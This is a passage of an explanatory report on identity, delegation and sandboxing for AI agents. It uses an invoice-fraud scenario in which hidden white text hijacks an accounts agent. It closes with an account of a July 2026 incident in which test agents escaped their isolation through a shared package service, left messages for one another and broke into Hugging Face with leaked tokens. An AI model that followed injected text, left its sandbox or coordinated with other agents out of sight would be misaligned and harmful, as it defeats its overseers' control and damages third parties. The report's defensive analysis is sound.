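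If the agent reads a fraudster's account number from the supplier's file, the rich request will contain that number and the transaction token will protect it from alteration.

### A one-year key and a five-minute token

Many companies still use simpler credentials. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey by Gravitee, which sells API management software, in which 45.6% of organisations ran agents on shared API keys and 21.9% treated agents as having their own identities. API keys often last for months or years. The OpenID Foundation found that companies that had moved to tokens sometimes let them last four months, which made them little better than permanent keys. It recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes.

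A one-year key stolen at a random moment stays valid for another six months on average, compared with two and a half minutes for a five-minute token. Leaked credentials often sit in old logs, backups or shared code, and a five-minute token will almost certainly have expired before anyone finds it there.

Short lifetimes are less effective against software that can use a token immediately. Suppose a stolen token allows payments of up to £5,000 and the payment service accepts one request per second. In five minutes, an attacker could queue 300 payments worth £1.5 million for the Friday release. The company also needs narrow permissions to limit this loss. The payment token in the example allows one payment of £4,200 to the paper supplier. If the payment service refuses to accept it twice, a thief could only pay the supplier's invoice. An attacker who stays on the payment agent's machine can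 still collect each new token as it arrives.

Short-lived credentials also make the company depend more on its authorization server. If the server fails at 10:00, agents with five-minute tokens will stop working by 10:05. Automatic renewal prevents outages caused by forgotten certificate renewals, but the company still has to keep the issuing systems running. Kasselman and colleagues argue that automatic renewal removes the risk of an outage when a credential expires, which is true only while those systems work. Short-lived credentials are probably still worth using for an agent that handles money.

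Some static keys are hard to avoid. The OpenID Foundation noted in March 2026 that direct access to most language models, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required an API key. The accounts agent might therefore have a certificate that changes every hour but still use a static key to send prompts to the model. A company can keep this key in a gateway outside the agent, similar to Anthropic's vault. Kasselman and colleagues rule out giving the model access to any of the agent's credentials.

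### WIMSE, AIMS and the Model Context Protocol

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group called Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE). The group is trying to make workload identities usable across clouds and platforms. SPIFFE's names already fit WIMSE's format. WIMSE's main credential, the Workload Identity Token, contains a public key, and IETF's *WIMSE Workload Credentials* (2026) requires a workload to prove that it holds the matching private key. This is stricter than SPIFFE, which also allows a bearer token as one form of SVID.

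The group had seven active drafts in June, according to the IETF's *Workload Identity in Multi System Environments* page, including documents on architecture, names, credentials and signed requests. These drafts can still change. Companies can already give programs credentials without long-lived secrets, and *Workload Identity Practices* (Rosomakho, 2026) describes how container and cloud platforms do this without the new drafts.

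Kasselman and colleagues extended this work to agents with a draft that defines an Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model of the functions a company needs rather than a product or protocol. The model starts with a name for each agent and adds credentials, authentication, authorization and monitoring. The first version, in March, had authors from four companies, including Amazon's cloud division. Authors from OpenAI and Okta had joined by July. According to the IETF's record, the WIMSE group had adopted the draft by 9 September and replaced it with a version under the group's own name. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, which is still some way from a finished standard.

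AIMS does not specify how Maria's request to "deal with" an invoice becomes S₀. Kasselman and colleagues expect this to happen in a planning stage, which they place outside the document's scope. If a language model does the planning after reading the invoice, an injected line could affect which permissions the agent requests. A company could reduce this risk by fixing the permissions for each type of task in advance, or by doing the planning before the agent opens any email.

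The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects many agents to their tools. NIST's February concept paper says that OAuth is the main way of authorizing agents in MCP and that the specification follows OAuth 2.1, which is still a draft. In April, Otsuka and colleagues listed several weaknesses in how MCP authorizes tools. An agent logged in to an MCP server can use every tool on it without a separate check for each. A compromised server exposes the permissions of all its tools. Each tool may keep its own log, and a tool call contains no reference to the approval that allowed it.

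Careful design can address some of these problems. The Coalition for Secure AI's invoice agent uses separate MCP servers for invoices, purchase orders and payments, each with a limited credential, so an attacker who took over the invoice server would not gain access to the payment tool. Kasselman and colleagues also warn against tools forwarding an agent's token to other services, and recommend that the tools exchange it for a new one. The missing link between a tool call and its approval is harder to fix from outside, because every server has to record the link in a format the others can read.

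### Long chains, revocation and copies of an agent

Within one company, a single authorization server issues all the tokens, so it can check that permissions narrow at each step and add each agent to the nested actor field. Its signature on the payment token is good evidence that Maria's authority passed through both agents. Otsuka and colleagues say that no deployed protocol can prove, by the third or fourth hop, which person authorized which agent to take a particular action, but the evidence within one company is better than this suggests.

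This evidence depends on the server and on agents using token exchange every time. If the payment agent called the payment service with only its own certificate, the record would not show Maria or the accounts agent. The OpenID Foundation warns that the last service in a chain may see only the last agent. An attacker who took control of the server could also produce a false chain. Otsuka and colleagues propose that every agent sign a statement naming both the party that gave it the task and the agent it passes the task to. An investigator could then check the chain without relying on the authorization server alone. For a company that already trusts its own server, the extra signatures would be useful but not urgent.

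Stopping a chain partway through is harder than recording it. Suppose the security team discovers at 10:04 that an attacker has hijacked the accounts agent, and revokes the accounts token. The payment service normally checks tokens by verifying the authorization server's signature, without contacting the server. The payment token's signature is still valid, so the service will accept the token until it expires at 10:07.

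The payment service could ask the authorization server about every token it receives. This closes the gap but delays each request and makes the server essential to every payment. The authorization server could instead send revocations to the services as they happen. The Shared Signals Framework, another OpenID standard, provides a format for such messages, and Kasselman and colleagues require services that receive them to act "without undue delay". The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that revoking one token also cancel every token derived from it, so the authorization server has to record which tokens came from which. A five-minute expiry may be enough for small payments, but checking with the server each time seems worth the delay for large ones. Revocation doesn't cancel a payment already in Friday's queue, so someone has to remove it.

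At the end of the month, the company might run 20 copies of the accounts agent to clear a backlog. All 20 match the same registration entry, so SPIRE gives them the same name, although each has its own keys. The IETF's WIMSE architecture allows for this, since it defines a workload as software that may have one or more running instances. With a shared name, the company needs only one set of rules. But if one copy reads a malicious email and prepares a fraudulent payment, a log that contains only the shared name won't show which copy it was, and the security team would have to stop all 20.

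The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a separate identity for each running copy of an agent, though it also describes a pattern in which cooperating agents share a service account. A company could end each copy's name with a different number, write access rules for the part of the name that all copies share, and record the full name in its logs. The logs should also record the task, since one copy may work for Maria at 10:00 and for a colleague at 10:05. Separate names alone won't stop someone from starting an extra copy within the company's systems, because it would meet the same conditions as the others. Otsuka and colleagues argue that reliably telling copies apart requires a link to particular hardware, and a draft posted at the IETF proposes credentials for copies that run in hardware-protected environments.

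### What delegation does about a hijacked agent

Suppose the white text about a change of bank leads the accounts agent to ask the payment agent to pay £4,200 to the attacker's account. Every credential is again valid, and all three tokens correctly show Maria as the subject. Otsuka and colleagues call this "puppeteering".

The narrow permissions still help, but only if the company defines "the paper supplier" outside the agent's control. If S₂ contains only the supplier's name and the payment service accepts whatever account number comes with it, the fraud succeeds. If the payment service keeps its own list of approved suppliers and their account numbers, it can check the requested account number against the list and refuse the payment if they differ. The accounts agent must not be able to edit that list, because the attacker could then change the number there first. The agent may still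 keep a supplier's file in its memory, but the payment service shouldn't rely on that file.

This control works because the company can store the right account number and check payments against it. Many agent tasks have no correct answer that can be stored in advance. If Maria asks an agent to choose a new paper supplier, injected text could lead it to recommend the attacker's company. The recommendation would be within the agent's permissions, and the payment service would have nothing to compare it with. Tokens can limit the resources the agent uses to choose a supplier, but they can't show whether injected text influenced the choice.

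### Whether agents need a new kind of identity

NIST regards established identity standards as the foundation for agents. It says the standards "will need to evolve", but companies can already issue short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for a particular service. Kasselman and colleagues also build on existing standards and propose no new protocols. The Coalition for Secure AI tells companies to extend their current identity systems rather than build a separate one for agents.

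Otsuka and colleagues argue that more engineering on existing systems will not be enough, and that agents need identity infrastructure "designed from first principles". They cite four differences between agents and people. An agent has no body, only software and settings that others can change. Its working context often resets. It can act differently on the same input, so its past behaviour is a poor guide to what it will do next. It has no legal standing, and any authority it has comes from a person or an organisation.

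These differences support a new foundation less strongly than the report suggests. Ordinary server programs also lack bodies and legal standing, and SPIFFE already identifies them when a company runs thousands of copies. People can be unpredictable too. Maria's staff pass proves who she is but doesn't guarantee that she'll follow the payment rules, so companies also use spending limits, second approvals and audits. Agents do differ from Maria in one important way, because a stranger's email can take control of them in the middle of a task. That is a strong reason to check their actions closely, but the checks don't have to be part of the identity system.

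The two sides are closer on practical measures than their language suggests. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and WIMSE as ready for production. Like NIST, they recommend short-lived credentials, proof of possession and attenuation. Several of their research proposals, such as signed delegation chains, would extend existing methods, and NIST acknowledges that current standards don't yet meet all its principles. The report's criticism that the security section of the AIMS draft was only a placeholder is now partly out of date. It was true of the March version, but the July version has a short section that mostly refers readers to the security advice in other standards, so it still gives little analysis of threats specific to agents.

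Otsuka and colleagues differ from NIST mainly on what an identity should prove. In NIST's view, an identity system establishes who is acting, for whom and with what permissions, and other controls deal with behaviour. Otsuka and colleagues define an agent's identity as a continuing match between what its operator declares it to be and what it is observed to do. By that definition, identity has failed if a hijacked agent still holds a valid certificate. They want the credential check to use results from systems that detect unusual behaviour, so that a hijacked agent automatically loses access.

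A company can use such detection without accepting the wider definition. The authorization server could refuse to issue new tokens when a monitor flags unusual behaviour by the accounts agent, and AIMS already allows risk signals to affect access. But the monitor will make mistakes whether or not it counts as part of the identity system. If the agent handles 100 invoices a week and the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, it will interrupt about one legitimate payment a week. It could still miss a fraudulent £4,200 payment to a new account, because a supplier changing banks would look much the same.

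NIST limited its initial project to agents inside companies and left out agents from untrusted outside sources, but many of the hardest cases that Otsuka and colleagues describe involve several organisations. Maria's company can settle most questions about delegation by making one authorization server responsible for them. When the paper supplier's agent contacts Maria's company about an invoice, however, the two companies share no such server, and neither has an existing reason to trust the other's tokens.

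## Identity between organisations: signed agent descriptions and portable credentials

A month after the first payment, the paper supplier's AI agent messages the accounts agent at Maria's company. It asks about an unpaid invoice and mentions that the supplier has changed banks. The two companies don't share an authorization server, so Maria's company needs other evidence that the sender acts for the supplier and is allowed to announce new bank details. It may also want to know whether this is the same agent it dealt with last month, running the same software.

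Two companies that often trade can exchange public keys when they sign a contract. In a market of 1,000 companies, this would require up to 499,500 separate arrangements. Several schemes instead let a company publish or present evidence that strangers can check.

### Agent Cards and signed web requests

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol from Google, now run by the Linux Foundation, that lets agents from different makers exchange messages. An agent that accepts requests publishes an Agent Card, a short structured file usually kept at a standard place on its company's website. The Card lists the agent's name, provider, address for messages, skills and accepted login methods. The publisher can also sign the Card, so that anyone with the publisher's public key can check that nobody has altered it since.

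A signature doesn't make the Card's contents true, because the publisher wrote the list of skills. It also doesn't identify the sender of a message, since anyone can download the supplier's Card. A2A relies on existing methods such as OAuth tokens and mutual TLS for that. The Card does allow an easy precaution, the automated equivalent of phoning the supplier on a known number. Maria's company can fetch the Card from the website it already has on file for the supplier, and send its question about the bank details to the address in the Card instead of replying to the message.

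Web Bot Auth, a scheme developed at the IETF, uses HTTP Message Signatures to identify the sender of a web request. The supplier publishes its agent's public keys in a directory on its website. Each of the agent's requests includes a pointer to that directory and a signature that covers the destination and an expiry time. Maria's company fetches the key and checks the signature. If the signature is valid and current, the sender held a private key that matches a public key on the supplier's website.

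Websites need this mainly to tell genuine crawlers and agents from programs that impersonate them, and it works well for that. It is weaker evidence that a request to change bank details is genuine. The minimum signature doesn't cover the body of the message, which contains the account number. The signature also doesn't show whether anyone at the supplier allowed the agent to discuss bank details. Both schemes also depend on the website's domain name. A fraudster who registers a domain one letter away from the supplier's can publish a valid Card and valid keys there, and the company will notice only if it compares the domain with its own records.

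### Decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) starts from two World Wide Web Consortium standards, decentralised identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials. A DID is a name that its owner creates from a public key. Looking up a DID returns a document with the owner's public keys and contact addresses. This document often comes from a blockchain, a shared record that no single organisation controls. A verifiable credential is a signed statement about the holder of a DID. Ramil and colleagues argue that agents need owner-created names because people can copy and retire agents very quickly, across platforms with no common registrar.

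The supplier could use the two standards as follows:

1. Its agent creates a key pair and a DID.
2. A business registry issues a credential to the supplier, confirming that the supplier's own DID belongs to that company. The supplier's finance director signs a second credential with the supplier's key, which permits the agent to discuss invoices until 31 December.
3. The agent contacts Maria's company, which replies with a fresh random number. The agent signs the number with its private key and presents both credentials.
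4. Maria's company checks the signatures, the dates and whether an issuer has revoked either credential. It also decides whether it trusts each issuer to make that kind of statement.

The last decision matters most, and for this payment, evidence about the account is more useful than evidence about the agent. A registry can confirm that the supplier exists, but it probably doesn't have the supplier's account number, which the supplier's bank does have. If the bank signed a credential linking the new account to the supplier's legal name, Maria's company could verify the change however the message arrived, even if an attacker had taken over the supplier's agent. British banks already offer a similar check on payees' names.

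Ramil and colleagues propose extending an agent's identity beyond its key to include a fingerprint of the model and its configuration, a record of behaviour such as response times and refusal rates, and credentials that tie the agent to a responsible person. They contribute a formal model with three security theorems but list no experiment. The model fingerprint would be hard to supply. A company that rents a model from OpenAI or Anthropic never receives the weights, the numbers that make up the model, so it can't compute their hash.

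### A certificate that covers the agent's tools

An agent can keep the same key and owner while gaining new powers. Suppose the supplier's agent has a certificate for answering questions about invoices, and an employee then installs a plugin that lets it browse the web. An ordinary certificate stays valid. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, calls this "silent capability escalation" and sets three requirements for preventing or investigating such problems:

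- **Capability integrity.** The identity covers the model and every tool the agent can use. Any change cancels the credential until a person or organisation approves it again.
- **Behavioural verifiability.** Someone other than the agent can check that it ran the process its credential declares.
- **Interaction auditability.** Every exchange between agents, or between an agent and a person, leaves a tamper-evident record.

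Zhou's certificate contains the agent's identifier and public key, the identifier of whoever certified it, the model's provider, name and version, a list of tools, limits on what the agent may access or delegate, a statement of how reproducible its outputs are, and start and end dates. The certifier signs all of this. For each tool, the list gives a name, a version, a hash of the code and the permissions. Software puts the list into a standard order and format and hashes it:

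H = SHA-256(standardised list of tools)

When the agent asks for access, the verifier first checks the chain of signatures up to a root it trusts and confirms that each step narrows the limits. It then hashes the agent's current list of tools and refuses access unless the hash matches H in the certificate. Finally, it checks that the agent's limits allow the request and that nobody has revoked the certificate. The new browser plugin would change this hash, so the supplier's agent would lose access until someone certified it again.

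The verifier needs a source for the current list. In one of Zhou's demonstrations, a proxy between the agent and its tools can enforce the list on each call. Maria's company has no such proxy inside the supplier, so a dishonest supplier could send the certified list while keeping an extra tool running. Zhou's security analysis assumes that agents may be compromised but that the people and organisations above them are not. That assumption is reasonable inside one company but much less so between strangers. If a tool's code is secret, the hash covers only the public description, so the maker could change the code without changing H.

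A supplier may also prefer not to show customers its full list of tools. Zhou offers a version that lets the agent prove its certificate is valid while revealing only selected fields. Checking this proof takes 13.8 milliseconds, 142 times as long as checking the ordinary certificate, but the delay would make no practical difference to an invoice. An optional field of an Agent Card can hold the certificate and the tool hash.

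### Checking the model by running it again

An agent could be using a different model from the one its certificate names. To check, Zhou suggests replaying some of the agent's work. A verifier runs the declared model on the recorded input, with the same settings and as little random variation as possible, and compares the new output with the agent's original. The score is the number of character positions where the two outputs match, divided by the length of the longer one. The agent passes if its score reaches a threshold.

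Zhou derives a bound on what a substitute model could get away with. If it passes n checks on independent prompts drawn from the agent's normal work, then with 99% confidence the share of prompts on which it would fail is at most

ε = 1 − 0.01^(1/n)

Fifty passes bring ε down to about 9%, and reaching 1% takes 459. At 100 invoices a week, a 9% bound still allows nine bad outputs a week, and a substitute that produced bad outputs only for one supplier's invoices could easily stay below it. The threshold can also miss small, harmful changes. In a 1,000-character payment instruction, replacing an eight-digit account number changes at most eight characters, for a score of at least 0.992, which is above every threshold Zhou uses. Only requiring identical output would catch the change, and few models can meet that requirement.

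Zhou tested how repeatable models are by sending the same prompts to nine models from seven providers. The paper describes 100 prompts with ten repetitions each, which would make 9,000 calls, but reports 5,400. Two outputs from the same model had an average similarity score of 0.538, compared with 0.114 for outputs from different models. Claude Haiku 4.5 repeated itself almost exactly, scoring 0.987, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.617 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169.

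At the best single threshold, 0.146, the rate of rejecting the right model and the rate of accepting a wrong one add up to about 43%, based on Zhou's figures. A company couldn't sensibly block a payment over one failed replay, though combining many comparisons would reduce the errors. The three models in the study that reason at length before answering scored between 0.17 and 0.40. Leading models now commonly work this way, so replay may suit them poorly.

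Zhou also trained hidden behaviours into three small open models, and replay exposed the altered versions in about 99% of cases with only ten prompts. These versions were easy to detect, though, because their outputs matched the originals' with an average score of 0.057, lower than the score for unrelated models in the other experiment. Zhou leaves open how well replay would catch a subtler change.

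The fullest test used a team of five research agents making real calls to Claude. In 90 runs without an attack, covering 630 tool calls, the system raised no false alarms and added about 10 milliseconds to a one-minute run. That figure can't include replay, which needs another call to the model. The system caught all seven attacks that Zhou staged, while OAuth and ordinary activity logs caught none. But Zhou designed both the attacks and the defences, and each attack broke a rule that the system enforces. With a threshold of 0.85, replay caught an agent whose output had nothing in common with the declared model's. Claude Sonnet 4's average score against itself was 0.823, so some honest outputs would also fail.

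Replay is harder between companies because the verifier needs the supplier's prompts and access to the same version of the model. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, can keep the prompts and outputs private. In Zhou's version, the proof shows only that two texts are similar enough, so Maria's company would still have to trust whoever ran the model the second time.

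Even perfect replay would not expose the white-text fraud. The recorded input includes the injected line, so the genuine model would probably follow it again and produce the same fraudulent request. A false account number loaded from memory would reappear in the same way. Zhou acknowledges that the system can trace injected content afterwards but doesn't block it. The system's records contain hashes of each input and output, signed by both agents, so the supplier could not later deny the message. Each company would have to keep the original text, since nobody can recover it from a hash.

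### Proving which program ran

Someone who steals an agent's key can run any program and sign the results, so *Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to show the receiver more than who holds the key. Its agent identifier combines a hash of the agent's program, a hash of its security profile, an identifier for its owner and a readable name. The owner proves to an approved institution that they are a real legal person, then registers the agent on a blockchain.

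To authenticate, the agent produces a zero-knowledge proof that the registered program ran and gave the stated output. The proof covers three stages: a match between the operator's face and a stored template, a match between the local profile and the registered one, and then each turn of the agent's work. Every turn's proof also verifies the one before it, so an attacker can't skip or reorder steps. The language model runs on a remote service, and the proof shows only that the reply came from that service's server. Lin and colleagues describe and measure something narrower than Zhou does, who says the system proves the model's whole computation in about 120 seconds.

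On an Apple M1 machine, the paper's prototype took 15 seconds to prove the face match, 31 to prove the profile and about 38 to 40 to prove each turn of work. Checking a turn took 43 to 93 milliseconds. An invoice that needed three turns would take nearly three minutes to prove, including the face match and profile, which is tolerable for a Friday payment run but slow for a conversation. The proofs grew from 737 kilobytes at the first turn to 1,236 at the third, although the paper's appendix describes them as constant in size. At that rate, a 20-turn task would produce a proof of about 5.5 megabytes.

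Lin and colleagues tested speed and blockchain costs. They argue for their security claims but did not test them by staging attacks. They say the face match prevents "command injection", by which they mean someone else taking control of the agent. The face match would not stop prompt injection, because the right program, started by the right person, can still read a malicious email.

### Which parts of an agent its identity should cover

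Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Individuation*, take almost the opposite approach. They argue that an identity based on a hash of the program or the model's weights cannot survive the agent's first update. They instead hash the agent's mandate, its prohibited actions and the most authority its operator allows. They deliberately leave out memory, weights, skills and tool versions so that the agent can keep learning under one identity. A fixed gate checks the effect of each proposed action against those limits, and widening them requires the operator's signature.

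The schemes cover very different parts of an agent:

| Scheme | Key | Operator | Program code | Model | Tools | Delegated authority | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed Agent Card | Publisher's key | Named in the Card | No | No | Described as skills | No | No |
| Web Bot Auth | Yes | Website domain | No | No | No | No | No |
| DID with credentials | Yes | If an issuer vouches | If an issuer vouches | If an issuer vouches | If an issuer vouches | If an issuer vouches | Not normally |
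| Zhou | Yes | Through the certificate chain | Tools only | Provider, name and version | Yes | Limits on access and delegation | No |
| Lin and colleagues | Owner's key | Yes | Yes | No | Those built into the program | In a separate credential | Session state in the proofs, not in the identity |
| Qin and colleagues | Operator's key, for changes | Signs changes | Gate only | No | No | Upper limit | No |
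| Ramil and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Configuration | Hash of the weights | Not listed | Yes, for a limited time | Not listed |

None of the identities includes stored memory, which changes too often to be part of an identity. If the accounts agent's identity were a hash of everything, including its supplier files, saving one new supplier's account number would give it a new identity. Other companies would no longer recognise the agent, and any approval tied to the old hash would lapse. If the agent saved ten suppliers a week, it would go through more than 500 identities in a year. In the system of Lin and colleagues, each change would also need an update on the blockchain.

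But an identity that omits memory doesn't change when an attacker replaces the account number in the supplier's file. The agent still has the same key, program, model and tools, so every check in the table gives the same result, and the agent's next payment goes to the attacker. The continuity problem is that the company wants an identity that stays the same while the agent learns, but also wants a warning when something the agent has learned changes its behaviour.

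Zhou justifies the omission by arguing that tools determine what an agent can do, whereas memory and messages influence what it chooses to do. The distinction works well for permissions, since a note in memory can't give the accounts agent a payment tool it lacks. Qin and colleagues prove a related result, that nothing the agent learns can widen its authority, provided the gate evaluates effects correctly and the agent can't alter the gate. However, an agent allowed to make payments could still send £4,200 to the wrong account without exceeding its tools or authority. The experiments by Qin and colleagues provide evidence that the gate works on a limited set of software tasks, but don't test whether one company can recognise another's agent.

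Ramil and colleagues include behaviour monitoring because it could in principle reveal changes that the hashes miss. In their example, an agent with a declared response time of under 200 milliseconds takes 220, which raises a flag. They note that a busy server could cause this as easily as a malicious change. Qin and colleagues tried to tell models apart by their answers to 24 multiple-choice questions about acceptable conduct. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer to every question on all three attempts, so the test would not have detected a swap between them. Both models got full marks, and harder questions might separate them. But since the test couldn't distinguish two companies' models, it seems unlikely to detect a change as small as one altered account number.

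A more practical answer is to keep the agent's name stable and record its changing state separately. An agent could keep its certificate and sign a new hash each time its memory changed, much as a company keeps its registration number while filing new accounts each year. Lin and colleagues do something similar within a session by including a hash of the conversation so far in each proof. Maria's company could tell from the hash that the supplier's agent had changed its memory since last month, but not whether the agent had saved a customer's opening hours or a fraudster's account number. Someone would still need to inspect the change and its source.

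### Stolen keys, fake companies and tracking

A thief who copies the private key of the supplier's agent can sign web requests and present its credentials as if they were the agent. Keeping the key in a security chip makes copying harder. Lin and colleagues say the thief would also have to run the registered program and pass the face match. As they describe it, however, the proof shows that two face templates match, but not that either came from a live camera. An attacker who copied the profile file, which contains the stored template, could apparently submit that template twice and pass.

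Once the supplier discovers the theft, it has to warn companies that share no server with it. It can remove the key from its website, but a customer that saved a copy may go on accepting it. Short expiry dates limit how long this can last. An issuer can also publish a list of revoked credentials, and Lin and colleagues let the owner mark an agent as deregistered on the blockchain, where anyone can see it. All of these measures work only if the receiver checks again before it acts, which is worth doing for every change of bank details. They also require the supplier to be honest. If the supplier is the fraudster, Maria's company needs its own list of agents to refuse.

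Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid DIDs and copy models at negligible cost, and so run many agents that appear independent. If Maria's company asked an agent to find a new paper supplier, 500 glowing reviews from 500 agents might all come from one person. Lin and colleagues require each owner to prove that they are a real legal person, which makes this attack more expensive. One owner can still register many agents, so a company should count owners rather than agents when it weighs reviews. An attacker could also set up fake companies, but these matter less for existing suppliers, because Maria's company already holds their details.

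The features that let companies recognise an agent also let them track it. In the model of Ramil and colleagues, an agent can withhold most facts about itself but always discloses its DID, and their example uses one DID in two industries. Two of the paper supplier's customers could compare records and learn that they deal with the same agent. The blockchain in *Binding Agent ID* also shows which agents belong to the same owner, though it hides the owner's real name. An agent can avoid much of this tracking by using a different DID with each customer, but then it can't carry a good reputation from one to the next, and customers find it harder to spot a fraudster who starts again under a new name.

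Companies also have to decide which issuers' signatures to accept. DIDs let anyone create a name without permission, but a name without a trusted credential is of little use to Maria's company. If a few platforms became the only accepted issuers, they could shut out a small supplier by refusing it a credential, and an attacker who broke into one of them could issue convincing fakes. Ramil and colleagues raise the danger of a compromised issuer. They rely on monitoring behaviour to catch a swapped model that such an issuer has approved, which looks optimistic given how similar two leading models' answers were. Accepting several issuers, each for only the facts it knows, is a better safeguard. Public certificate logs like the web's, which Zhou cites as a model for the design, would help companies notice certificates that an issuer should never have signed.

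Maria's company may not need outside issuers for its existing suppliers. It could record each supplier's public key when it sets up the account, and have a person confirm any new key by phone, as they would a new bank account.

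## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the isolation of agent runtimes

Maria's company can use a public key on file to check which agent sent a message, but the key doesn't limit what an agent can open on the machine where it runs. For example, an invoice might arrive as a badly formatted spreadsheet, and the accounts agent's model might write a short program to extract the figures. Isolation is meant to keep that program from searching the disk for passwords or sending the supplier list to a stranger, even if white text in the spreadsheet influenced what the model wrote.

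In July 2026, agents that OpenAI believed it had isolated broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI and outside investigators have since published enough detail to tell which layers of isolation failed and which worked.

### What a sandbox shares with its neighbours

Every program depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which allocates memory and controls access to files and the network. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the kernel and the machine they share with other programs.

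An ordinary process has its own memory but shares the kernel, disk and network connection with every other process on the machine. It can usually read any file that its user account can read.

A container gives a group of processes its own files, process list and network address. But all the containers on a machine send their requests to the same kernel, which accepts several hundred kinds of request. A flaw in how the kernel handles any one kind may let a program inside a container take over the whole machine.

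Google's gVisor puts a program called a user-space kernel between the container and the real kernel. This program handles most requests itself and passes only a limited set to the real kernel. An attacker normally has to defeat gVisor and then find a flaw in the smaller part of the real kernel that gVisor uses. *The True Cost of Containing* (Young et al., 2019) found that simple requests took at least 2.2 times as long as in an ordinary container, and that opening and closing files on one kind of external storage took 216 times as long. These delays might not matter for an agent that waits several seconds for each model response, but they would noticeably slow an agent that compiles large programs.

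Amazon's Firecracker starts a small virtual machine with its own kernel, and the processor helps keep each machine's memory separate. The virtual machines still share the physical hardware and the software that manages them. *Firecracker* (Agache and colleagues, 2020) reported that a virtual machine started its application in under 125 milliseconds and needed less than 5 megabytes of extra memory. Starting a new one for each of 100 invoices a week would add less than 13 seconds in total. Both sets of measurements are several years old, but they suggest that an accounts agent could run in the stronger kinds of sandbox with acceptable overhead. None of these sandboxes protects the agent from the machine's owner, because that protection requires special hardware.

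### Controls that a sandbox does not supply

A virtual machine with an open internet connection would still let the altered program send the supplier list to an attacker. The company can prevent this by blocking all outgoing traffic except to the destinations the agent needs. For the accounts agent, these are the mailbox, the payment service and the model provider. The block has to cover every route to the internet, including the lookups that turn website names into addresses and any internal service that fetches material from the internet. It also has to run somewhere the agent can't change it.

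Credentials should also stay outside the sandbox, as in Anthropic's vault, so that an intruder can't copy them.

Separate storage gives each agent its own place to write and keeps logs where no agent can edit them. Barriers between agents block connections between sandboxes. These barriers are easy to weaken by accident, because two agents that can't connect directly can still exchange messages through any service that one can write to and the other can read.

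| Control | What it stops | What it leaves open | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Ordinary access to other programs' memory | The user account's files, the network and the shared kernel | Baseline |
| Container | Ordinary access to neighbours' files and programs | Flaws in the shared kernel | Close to zero for most computation |
| gVisor | Most direct contact with the machine's kernel | Flaws in gVisor and in the kernel functions it uses | Simple requests at least 2.2 times as long; some file operations 216 times |
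| Firecracker | Direct use of the machine's kernel by the agent's code | Flaws in the virtualisation software or the processor | Under 125 ms to start; under 5 MB of memory |
| Limits on outgoing traffic | Connections to unapproved destinations | Misuse of approved ones | No general figure; web requests often pass through a proxy |
| Credentials outside the sandbox | Copying of secrets | Misuse through the proxy | No general figure; one extra step per call |
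| Separate storage | Changes to other agents' files and to logs | Anything the agent saves for its own later sessions | No general figure; some duplicated data |
| Barriers between agents | Direct connections | Messages through shared services | No general figure; agents lose shared caches |

### The boundary OpenAI intended

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack. Each agent had to break into a target program in the way the task specified and retrieve secret text called a flag. OpenAI describes the set-up in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published on 26 August. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards against cyber attacks for the test to find out the most the models could do. Containing the agents therefore depended more on isolation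 than it would in a normal product.

Each run had its own container, and OpenAI controlled the network separately. The agents had no direct internet access but needed to install software packages, so OpenAI let them use Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog and hosted on OpenAI's own network. Artifactory could fetch packages from the internet and keep copies. OpenAI expected this to be safer than letting containers contact public package sites themselves. By design, many of the containers shared a credential for the service.

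The intended boundary had an exception, because an agent could not connect to the internet itself but could send requests to a program that did. The agents were also not supposed to be able to communicate with one another, but they all used the same instance of that program.

### From the first notes to the break-in

The problem began during training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach, so it left a note in Artifactory asking any agent with the file to upload it. The next day, other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. The shared credential allowed them to write files, so they didn't need to exploit a vulnerability.

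| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Left and found notes in the package service | |
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the service | An OpenAI team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
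| 4–6 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and set up new message boards | OpenAI had resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 9 July | Gained control of the virtual machine around a sandbox in two cases | Network controls refused a direct connection, but the agent got out through the package service |
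| 10 July | Found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shared them | |
| 11–12 July | Broke into Hugging Face's production systems | |
| 13 July | Took code from Hugging Face and regained administrator access to the package service | Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19–20 July | Took over part of OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI received an alert, stopped the tests and connected its agents with the attack |
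| 21 July | | OpenAI disclosed its part |

On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI fixed the flaw that had given agents administrator access but did not remove the package service. Agents reached the internet through it again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt version came online. The rebuild also erased the messages on the old board, but some of the models had been trained while agents were using it. OpenAI says that training had rewarded similar behaviour, which probably made the models more likely to think of the idea again.

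The credentials that agents found on 10 July were Hugging Face users' bearer tokens, which required no proof of possession. The agents could use these tokens to upload material to Hugging Face, and they then used flaws in its systems to run their own commands there. They ran code on 41 of its production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from running code in one place to having administrator access in several groups of machines.

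### How separate agents came to work together

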